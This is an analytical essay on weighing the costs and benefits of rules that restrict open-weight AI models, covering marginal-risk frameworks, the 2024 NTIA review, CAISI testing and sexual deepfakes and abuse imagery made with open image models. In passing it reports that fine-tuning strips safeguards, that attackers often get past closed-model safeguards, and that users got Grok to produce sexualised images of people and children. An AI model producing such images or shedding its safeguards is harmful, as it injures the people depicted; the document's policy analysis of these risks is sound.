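# Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Rules That Affect Open AI Models

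## Open models, cost-benefit analysis and marginal risk

Anyone can download, change and run an open AI model. The best-known AI products use closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Users reach them through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China have published open models. Small firms, universities and hobbyists build on these models without asking permission. Fraudsters and hostile states can do the same, and nobody can take a model back once it is published.

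Governments have been arguing since 2023 over whether to restrict the release of open models. One established way to settle such an argument is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate and compare a rule's benefits and costs. This method is hard to apply to open models because their benefits are spread across many people whom nobody counts, and the gravest harms are disasters that have not happened and may never happen.

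### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it does with any input. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

AI models can be open to different degrees. A developer can keep a model in-house, sell access through an interface, give the weights to vetted researchers, or publish them for anyone to use. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, or "open model". The developer of an open-source model also releases the training code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model, all under a free licence. Many models that people call open-source don't meet this definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example, because its licence departs from the accepted criteria for open-source software. Lawmakers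 have written their own definitions, so a model can count as open-source under one statute but not another.

In its 2024 review of open models, the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described three consequences of publishing a model's weights. One is that users can modify the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, the refusal training and filters meant to stop harmful use. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

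The developer also can no longer track or recall the model. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who already have it can pass it on. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network with no central operator that could be ordered to remove the file.

Finally, the model runs on private hardware, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company, but a scammer can also use it without being monitored. This is less true of the largest models, which usually need rented data-centre machines, because the companies that rent out those machines can see more of how the model is used than its developer can.

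### The innovation commons

Much of the case for leaving open models alone rests on the innovation commons, the shared stock of models, code and know-how that anyone may build on without asking permission. CSET describes how people post models on repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub, others adapt them and post the results, and communities form around the exchange. Newcomers can start from these models and skip the most expensive step, training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing used to train the Llama 2 series cost around $6 million in early 2024 prices, which people who downloaded the models did not have to pay.

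Open models support scientific research that closed interfaces cannot. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals. To repeat an experiment, they also need the same model to remain available, but companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have refused to produce.

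They also list reasons to discount the benefits. Developers of open models rarely see how people use them, so they lack the feedback that helps closed models improve. Researchers can't answer many scientific questions using the weights without the training data. Even with cheap access to models, only a small number of companies make the chips. CSET adds that free models may reduce the revenue that pays for expensive research, and that many would-be users lack the data or computing power to do much with the weights.

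A handful of companies made many of the popular open base models, and a very large number of people build on them. If a rule led a few of those companies to stop releasing models, it could end downstream projects that the rule doesn't cover, and compliance costs would not include that loss. Economists have tried to estimate the value of open software and open models, but an agency would still have to work out how much of that value a particular rule would destroy.

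### How US agencies weigh a rule

In the United States, Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how federal agencies analyse the costs and benefits of rules with large economic effects. OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the OMB branch that reviews regulations, breaks the work into nine steps. For a rule on open models, the steps would be roughly as follows.

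1. The agency states why the rule is needed, usually by naming a market failure. Here it would be that a developer who publishes weights does not pay for what strangers do with them.
2. It defines the baseline, its best forecast of the world without the rule. The forecast has to include the models that foreign developers will publish whatever the agency does.
3. It chooses a time horizon, no longer than it can reasonably foresee.
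4. It identifies alternatives. At a minimum it compares its preferred option with a stricter one and a looser one, and it also considers not regulating at all. If the preferred option were compulsory testing before release, the stricter one might be a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models, and the looser one a duty to report test results.
5. It lists the consequences of each option, side effects included, and describes separately who gains and who pays.
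6. It puts numbers on the effects, and money values where it can.
7. It discounts future effects, marking them down by a fixed percentage for each year of delay.
8. It weighs whatever it could not count or price.
9. It describes the uncertainty in the result.

Steps 6 and 8 cause the most trouble, because a number in a summary table tends to get more attention than a paragraph of description. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency finished a rule on gas turbines and stopped giving a money value to the health benefits of cleaner air, though it still counted the tonnes of pollution avoided. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said the old money values conveyed more certainty than it had, and critics answered that it was now valuing lives at zero. For rules on open models, both the costs and the benefits include things with no market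 price, such as scientific freedom and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered epidemic.

The answer also depends on which edition of Circular A-4 applies. OMB issued a revised text in November 2023. *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, instructed OMB to revoke that text and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003, which is now in force. The economist Cordes (2026), who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, goes through the differences in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

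The largest difference is in discounting. The 2003 edition uses a default rate of 7% a year, with 3% as a lower alternative, while the 2023 draft proposed 1.7%. A disaster that would cost $100 billion thirty years from now has a present value of about $13 billion at 7% and about $60 billion at 1.7%. Analysts who worry about distant catastrophes therefore have a harder time making their case under the 2003 edition, which is now in force. Cordes thought 1.7% was too low and suggested about 3%. The draft also encouraged agencies to give extra weight to gains and losses among poorer people, whereas the 2003 edition has them describe such effects separately. The 2003 edition also keeps effects outside the United States out of the main total, so the effects on a foreign clinic that relied on a free American model would be reported separately.

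The same executive order also requires an agency to identify at least ten old regulations to repeal for each new one, regardless of the new rule's benefits. Rules that concern national security or foreign affairs are exempt, so a restriction on open models could be exempt or not, depending on the grounds the government gives for it.

### One formula and an invented example

Applied to a restriction on open models, the method comes down to this:

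> Net benefit = (probability of harm × size of harm × share due to openness × share the rule prevents) − benefits lost − compliance and enforcement costs

The product in brackets is the harm that the rule avoids in an average year. The share due to openness is the fraction of the harm that would not occur if the same models had stayed closed. The share the rule prevents is less than one because old copies keep circulating and developers beyond the rule's reach keep publishing.

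All figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion. Half of that risk is due to openness, and a rule would prevent 40% of that half. The rule would then avoid expected losses of 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.4, or $0.2 billion a year. If it also eliminated $1 billion a year in benefits from open models and cost $0.05 billion a year to comply with and enforce, its net cost would be $0.85 billion a year, and an agency following the formula would drop it.

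The break-even probability is the annual chance of disaster at which the rule's benefits equal its costs. Here it is $1.05 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.5 × 0.4) = 5.25%. Someone should favour the rule only if they believe the true chance is higher. Circular A-4 recommends this method, which it calls threshold analysis, for effects that an agency cannot quantify.

If the disaster costs $1 trillion and everything else stays the same, the rule avoids an expected $2 billion in losses a year, almost twice what it costs. The break-even probability drops to about 0.5%.

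| Yearly chance of disaster | Net benefit if it costs $100 billion | Net benefit if it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$1.03 billion | −$0.85 billion |
| 1% | −$0.85 billion | +$0.95 billion |
| 5.25% | 0 | +$9.45 billion |
| 10% | +$0.95 billion | +$18.95 billion |

The result therefore depends on estimates of the probability and harm of an event that nobody has seen, and experience corrects them very slowly. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If the yearly chance is 5.25%, the chance of ten years without one is still about 58%. Ten years without a disaster would hardly move a sensible person from one estimate to the other, even though the $100 billion version of the rule is a clear mistake at 1% and breaks even at 5.25%. Advocates can exploit this by assuming a harm high enough to justify almost any restriction, or a probability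 low enough to justify none.

The other terms matter too, and they are easier to study. If openness accounts for a tenth of the trillion-dollar risk instead of half, the break-even probability rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so a 1% probability would no longer justify the rule.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues built a method for estimating marginal risk, the extra risk of misuse that open models bring beyond the risk that closed models and older technologies such as web search already pose.

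In late 2023, researchers at MIT examined what a malicious person could learn from open language models about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. They concluded that policymakers had to keep model weights from spreading, but they had not checked what the same person could learn from the internet. When RAND, a policy research institute, and OpenAI ran that comparison, participants with a language model did not do significantly better than participants with only the internet. The Kapoor team uses this episode to warn against measuring risk without a baseline in a plain-language companion to the paper, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The RAND and OpenAI results cover models of that time and do not establish whether later models add risk.

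Kapoor and colleagues tried the six-step framework on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

1. *Identify the threat*, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
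3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders stack several layers of protection, pay outsiders to report flaws, and run the same detection tools on their own systems.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with open models. A closed developer could in principle block such use, but hunting for flaws is also what honest security staff do, and telling the two apart is hard.
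5. *Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.* Models help here as well. Google, for one, had put them into its malware-scanning service.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to good tools, that they invest in using them, and that better models do not tip the balance towards attack.

In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk from open models that find software flaws to be low. Models are far better at finding these flaws now, so the assumptions under step 6 of the paper's framework need checking again before anyone relies on that conclusion.

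Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same six steps to sexual images made of people without their consent. Photo editing had long made such images possible, but a user can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then run the result on a laptop or phone. The developer of a closed model can enforce limits on its own service. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the marginal risk was considerable and that plausible defences would be difficult. The marginal risk of open models therefore has to be assessed separately for each threat.

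They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies are not necessarily wrong, but they are insufficient to show that openness adds risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open over closed models as unclear. The US government adopted the idea of marginal risk in 2024, with its own three-part test.

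A common mistake is to treat closed models as safe. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from the expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past safeguards about half the time. The added risk of openness is the difference between that level of protection and no dependable safeguards at all.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It has no way to trade benefits against risks, it does not account for what society loses when a model stays closed, and it covers only threats that somebody has thought of. In the formula, it helps with the share due to openness, and every other number must come from elsewhere.

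### Small steps that add up

Critics reasonably object that if each new model only has to be not much riskier than existing ones, a long series of releases that each look harmless can add up to a level of risk no one would have agreed to. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of disaster by a tenth of its previous level. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, though no reviewer ever considered an increase of more than a tenth.

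The closed models used for comparison also improve. The panel estimated in November 2025 that open models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a new open model will nearly always resemble something already on sale. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base a developer's duties on this gap, with the heaviest testing for releases that surpass the closed frontier and light measures for releases well below it. That is a sensible use of scarce testers, but a model could qualify for light measures in 2028 with abilities that would have required the heaviest testing in 2026, merely because closed models had improved.

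The panel's reply is to keep marginal analysis and add a ceiling on total risk. Regulators or companies first set the ceiling, then measure each release against both it and the previous release. The earlier framework from Kapoor and colleagues is compatible with this, since it permits baselines other than the status quo. The NTIA also denied that the existence of unsafe systems makes it wise to distribute another. Risk need not rise with capability if society's defences improve fast enough.

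I think this answers the logical complaint, but somebody still has to choose the ceiling and estimate how close the world is to it. That brings back the hardest number, the estimate of rare disasters that marginal analysis had seemed to avoid. The objection also proves less about openness than people often assume. If the creeping risk comes from both closed and open models becoming more capable, a rule that applies only to open models leaves much of that risk in place.

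### Choices that cannot be undone

The formula treats each year independently, but a developer cannot withdraw a published model. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before release.

In a 1974 paper on whether to build on wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how irreversibility affects a cost-benefit test. If one choice is permanent and waiting will bring better information, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value, that the ordinary test leaves out. Arrow and Fisher showed that it counts even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

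A second example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Publishing a model now brings $1 billion of benefit in the first year. There is a 90% chance that open copies are safe and a 10% chance that they are dangerous, and experience with a closed version will reveal which by the end of that year. Safe copies would bring another $3 billion of benefit in later years, while dangerous ones would cause $20 billion of harm.

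Publishing now is worth $1 billion + 0.9 × $3 billion − 0.1 × $20 billion, or $1.7 billion. That is above zero, so publishing passes the ordinary test. But waiting a year and publishing only if the news is good is worth 0.9 × $3 billion, or $2.7 billion. That is $1 billion more, even though waiting gives up the first year's benefits.

This result depends on two conditions, and either can fail. The first is that waiting must produce new information. The NTIA feared that evidence of danger might appear only after models, closed or open, had been released. If so, a pause during which nobody uses the model would reveal little, and releasing it closed first would reveal a good deal more.

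The other condition is that the $3 billion must still be available a year later. Restriction can do lasting damage too, because developers may stop publishing or move abroad, researchers may build their work around a closed product, and a few companies may entrench themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that keeping some models closed would hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. In the example, publishing at once becomes the better choice if the delay permanently destroys more than about 37% of the later benefits. Nobody really knows how likely that is. Bengio's panel lists the effect of open releases on competition and market concentration among the key gaps in the evidence.

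Option value is therefore a stronger argument for briefly delaying one unusually capable model than for a standing ban. A month's delay does little harm to the commons, but small losses accumulate over years of delaying model after model, just as small risks do.

### Five questions for any rule

To judge an actual rule, whether a proposal or a law already in force, one has to answer five questions.

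1. **How much harm does openness add?** The answer should name a threat, a comparison and a date, since a finding about the models of one year may not hold for the next.
2. **How much of that harm would the rule prevent?** Copies already in circulation and releases from other countries set an upper limit.
3. **What benefits would be lost?** Most of them belong to people downstream who may not know that the rule exists.
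4. **Who bears the cost of compliance?** A company with a legal department can absorb a testing requirement that would stop a university group, and an exemption for the small can hand them an advantage over everyone else.
5. **What can be reversed?** A legislature can repeal a ban, but it cannot recall a model, and it may not be able to bring back the developers who left while the ban was in force.

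## The 2024 US government review of open model weights

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies wide-ranging instructions on artificial intelligence. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights and to send the President a report with recommendations. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out this work.

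The NTIA opened its consultation on 26 February 2024 with a notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Federal Register, 2024). The agency asked nine groups of questions, from what "open" should mean to whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, and gave commenters 30 days to respond. It received 332 responses, held two public events, and on 30 July 2024 published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024).

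The NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open weights alone for now and build the capacity to act quickly if the evidence changed. In its press release, the NTIA (2024) called this "embracing openness". The report itself was less favorable, since the agency said there that it could not tell whether open models brought more marginal risk than marginal benefit.

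The order also defined which models the agency had to study. A "dual-use foundation model" was one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), that was very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The NTIA set its cutoff at 10 billion parameters but admitted that size was a poor guide to capability. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

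### Three conditions for a marginal risk or benefit

Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with closed models and with older technology. The NTIA kept both comparisons and added a third, with open models already in circulation. It applied all three to benefits as well as risks.

A risk or benefit counts as marginal only if its size differs between open and closed models. Chatbots make up facts whether or not their weights are public, so the resulting harm is not marginal. The lawyers whose brief relied on invented sources, for example, had used ChatGPT, a closed product. Help with drafting a letter is not a marginal benefit either, since both kinds of model can provide it. A clinic's ability to keep patient records on its own machines does count, because open weights let the clinic run the model there.

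The risk or benefit must also exceed what other technology brings, including AI models too small to fall under the order. This excludes the risk from a model that gives a fact about a toxin that any search engine returns, or that helps a hacker with an attack they can already run with a free toolkit.

Finally, the risk must go beyond what earlier open models have already made possible. Fraudsters can keep using Llama 2 to write phishing emails indefinitely, so banning the release of a successor that writes them no better would not reduce phishing. The NTIA considered this condition most relevant to policies that restrict weights, since those work best on models that nobody has released yet.

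An invented example shows how much of a model's apparent risk the conditions can exclude. Suppose online fraud costs people $8 billion a year when fraudsters have only search engines and small models, $9.2 billion once large closed models are on sale, and $9.9 billion once the first large open models are out. If a new open model pushed the total to $10 billion, the marginal risk of releasing it would be $0.1 billion a year, even if fraudsters used it in most of their schemes.

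The NTIA did not apply its own test strictly. Its firmest finding of added risk concerned sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, which people make with open models far below the size limit, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 860 million parameters. A strict comparison with smaller models would have excluded this harm, but the agency included it, explaining that it was extrapolating from small models to the larger ones under review. That was sensible, but it means the test's conditions are more a guide to judgement than a strict rule. The comparison with earlier open models also faces the "boiling frog" objection that each release may add little risk while the total grows.

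### What the NTIA put on each side

The agency found that no model of mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It was concerned about later models, especially any trained on confidential or specially selected data, but noted that making such weapons takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. It called the marginal risk from hacking unclear, and thought attackers would most likely benefit in the near term through phishing and similar deception. It weighed these risks against the defensive uses of open models. Security teams can adapt them to sensitive data without sharing that data with another company, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims.

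Many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models built abroad. The NTIA feared that rival states would use American models for military purposes without paying to train their own, and so get around US limits on chip exports. Open models could also spread American technology and please allies, and the agency named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as supporters of open models. The concern has since partly reversed, and US government testers now test open models from China.

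The evidence on elections was mixed. A fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire in January 2024 was made with a closed voice-cloning model. The NTIA doubted that the large open models available at the time made such fakes much worse. It was also unsure whether open models would increase discrimination, because users can remove a developer's protections against bias, but researchers with the weights can look for bias more thoroughly.

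On competition, the NTIA compared the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI chips in 2024 with the $2.6 billion requested over six years for the proposed national research computing programme. Downloadable weights do little to close that gap, but they help firms that build on the models, because those firms no longer depend on a supplier that might cut them off. The NTIA warned that having many such firms could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled the chips and the talent.

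### Restrict, monitor or promote

The NTIA compared three policies. One was to restrict open weights through bans, export controls, licences, or staged releases in which access widens as evidence comes in. This might keep a model trained on biological data away from amateurs and stop rival states from building on American work. But it would slow safety research and could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries, whose developers would keep publishing weights. Some commenters said the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, might protect the publication of weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software.

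At the other extreme, the government could accept openness or promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least and might help academics regain some ground in a field that private companies had taken over. But the government would be less able to anticipate new dangers and could end up paying for the damage.

The NTIA chose to monitor and prepare. It argued that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and that a ban would prevent much of the future evidence from being gathered, because outsiders learn about models by working with them. Monitoring would also let officials target a narrow class of future models if the case against them became strong. The agency conceded that this approach would need a lot of public money and burden companies, especially small ones, and that compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. If done badly, monitoring would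 use up the budget without reducing risk much.

This is only partly an option-value argument, because waiting preserves the government's choice about later models but not about models that developers publish in the meantime.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The NTIA recommended a programme that would run as a repeating cycle. To collect evidence, the government would conduct and fund research and encourage audits of models, or require them where it had the authority. Closed models that surpass every open one are especially worth auditing, because open models will probably match them within months or years. The NTIA called such early signs of what open models may soon be able to do "leading indicators". It wanted officials to keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have at least one indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible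 responses.

Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, which the NTIA called the policymaking runway. A restriction has to take effect within that time, because nobody can remove an ability from open models once one of them has it.

If a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government would consider acting. It might restrict weights, but controls on laboratory materials, stronger phishing filters or help for victims might work better.

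In an appendix, the NTIA worked through one case, the risk that AI lets more people build a weapon. It used two indicators: how much training a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help, and how hard it would be to get the materials. In the table, 0 means do nothing, 1 means restrict open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model, 2 means restrict materials, and 3 means control the use of sensitive data in fine-tuning closed models.

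| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

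The NTIA offered this grid only to illustrate the method, but the grid largely omits the marginal test. Neither indicator separates open models from closed ones, option 1 restricts both together, and the grid doesn't include the benefits that people would lose.

### Estimates of the lag in 2024

The NTIA asked commenters how far open models trailed closed ones and collected the answers in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of its report. The Center for AI Policy compared benchmark scores and estimated about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI suggested looking at human ratings and estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months, between OpenAI's GPT-2 and an open equivalent, to about eight, between GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta thought no general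 estimate was possible. EleutherAI, another publisher of open models, said the lag depended on funding, which a handful of rich backers could withdraw at any time.

These are historical figures, several of them from companies with a stake in the answer, and averaging them would mean little, but they allow a rough check of the NTIA's plan. The agency took nine months after the executive order to publish a report that changed no rules. If open models lag closed ones by eight months, an open model could match a new closed one before officials finished a study of that length, let alone drafted and enforced a restriction. Officials would therefore need to have the thresholds and responses ready before the warning came.

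### The review and the five questions

The NTIA did fairly well at assessing how much harm openness adds. It examined each threat separately and said what it was comparing, although its answers hold only for the models of 2024. It also gave good reasons to expect that a rule would prevent only some of that harm (foreign developers, existing copies, and small models outside the definition), but it did not estimate how much.

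The NTIA report put no money value on any benefit or risk. The NTIA wrote that the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what models could do. Circular A-4 applies to rules, and the NTIA was not proposing one, but it could still have used the circular's threshold analysis to calculate a break-even probability. Without such a figure, readers cannot tell from the report whether the decision was close, and both those who fear an epidemic and those who fear a monopoly can find support in its list of risks and benefits.

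The NTIA said compliance costs would likely hurt small companies, but it gave no figure for these costs either. On reversibility, it feared that evidence would come too late because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Its remedy is to test closed models first, which works as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones and their developers give officials access. This testing would still miss an open model that a little-known developer had trained on unusual data.

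### What became of the monitoring programme

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In a later order, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, he told officials to identify actions taken under the revoked order that conflicted with his policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. The NTIA's report had only recommended its programme and did not require other agencies to run one.

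The NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, to test leading models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but its core work of evaluating models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers stayed largely the same, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its official NIST page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. This latest change presumably follows the 2026 executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", which Dinner (2026) covers in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

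In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes the tests more useful as an early warning about open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Set beside the NTIA's recommendations, the duties that NIST lists for the centre look like this:

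| NTIA's recommendation in 2024 | CAISI's work in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audit closed models as an early warning | Tests them before and after release |
| Compel audits where appropriate | Relies on voluntary agreements |
| Measure the lag between closed and open models | Compares American and foreign systems; no open-closed comparison on the list |
| Set thresholds and link them to responses | Not on the list |
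| Track benefits and harms to society | Not on the list; the focus is on security |

The centre's position is also fragile. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that the centre had no permanent legal standing, and that one director had lost the job after four days because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that this would partly protect it from political pressure.

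The government can still end up testing open models only after their weights are public. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. MeriTalk reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST had also looked for companies able to host open models for such tests. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it after others had already downloaded the weights.

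Few developers fill the gap with tests of their own. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open models and checked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

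## Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery made with open image models

The NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues agreed that open models add to the harm from non-consensual sexual images. This harm already happens every day, so its probability in the net-benefit formula is 1. It is still unclear how much of the harm comes from openness and how much of it a rule could prevent.

### Why downloadable image models make abuse easier

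Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, without the limits that a closed service can enforce. Newer techniques change only a small part of the model, so fine-tuning no longer takes special equipment. Users can post the resulting variant for strangers to download, and one variant can produce any number of images.

### Deepfake variants on sharing sites

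In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted how many such variants people share openly on Civitai and Hugging Face, two large sites for posting models. They did not count pictures, and for ethical reasons they generated none themselves.

The researchers first collected every variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant it produced photorealistic depictions of real people. Users downloaded these 34,439 variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more heavily used variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both sites. Just over 2,000 depicted an identifiable person,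 and 96% of those depicted women.

The download figure doesn't show how many images people made, because some people download a variant and never use it, while others make thousands of pictures with it. The evidence of sexual intent is indirect. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", though Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The study also missed everything that people make at home or trade in private. The paper discloses that Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models, during the study.

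The NTIA's third condition is that a new open model must add to what earlier ones made possible. Although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, uploads of celebrity variants jumped that month. By December, 44% of the new lightweight Flux variants on Civitai depicted real people. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a better open model can add to this harm even when older ones remain in circulation.

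### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in UK law. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts counted 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

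That last comparison starts from a low base. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that the 2025 total was 14% above the previous year's, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. The rate for early 2026 is then about 1.8 times that of 2024, still a steep rise.

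Counts of AI-generated abuse imagery depend on where analysts look and what they recognise. Analysts often identify a picture as synthetic only because they know the real victim it depicts, so they probably miss many. AI-generated material remains a small part of all the abuse imagery the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles.

Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. Report Remove, a service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these may have been made with ordinary editing software.

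None of these totals separates open models from closed ones. But the IWF describes offenders fine-tuning models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the survivors again. Such training is much easier with access to the weights, so openness very likely matters more for this material than for crude fakes of film stars.

### Grok and the share due to openness

Closed services can also cause harm on this scale. People can use the image generator in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, through his social network X without downloading anything. In January 2026 there were widespread reports of users getting Grok to undress people in photographs and to sexualise images of children. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In End Violence Against Women's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law*, a campaign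 coalition repeated another source's estimate that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images.

Grok's 3 million images cannot be compared directly with Civitai's 15 million downloads, because one is a count of images and the other is a count of tool downloads. The Grok episode does show that a closed service with weak safeguards can reach people who would never install a model.

The share of harm due to openness can be smaller than the share of images made with open models, because some people would otherwise use other tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of abusive images come from open models, but half of the people making them would switch to a closed app or a photo editor if open models disappeared. Openness would then account for 40% of the harm. Each closed service with weak safeguards makes switching easier and so lowers the share due to openness. Nobody has measured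 the rate of switching, and it probably differs between a teenager making sexual deepfakes of a classmate and an offender who trains models on abuse photographs.

X could change Grok for all its users with one update, an option developers lose once they make a model's weights public. But this only helps if the owner uses it effectively. In early February, after X had announced new curbs, Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce sexualised images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit fakes still on the service in June. In October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation.

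### Who pays for each remedy

Governments and companies have tried or proposed four main remedies, which place the burden on different people. Rules that require labels on AI-made content help little here, because a labelled fake still humiliates the person in it.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | What lawful users may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on developers of general models | Every developer, including small firms and universities | Image quality, some subjects, or whole models |
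| Offences for tools made for abuse | Makers and suppliers of those tools, police and courts | Little, unless developers of general models fear prosecution |
| Takedown duties on platforms and model hosts | Platforms and hosts | Images and models removed by mistake |
| Pressure from payment companies | Hosts and their paying customers | Lawful adult or artistic work that a host drops to keep its card service |

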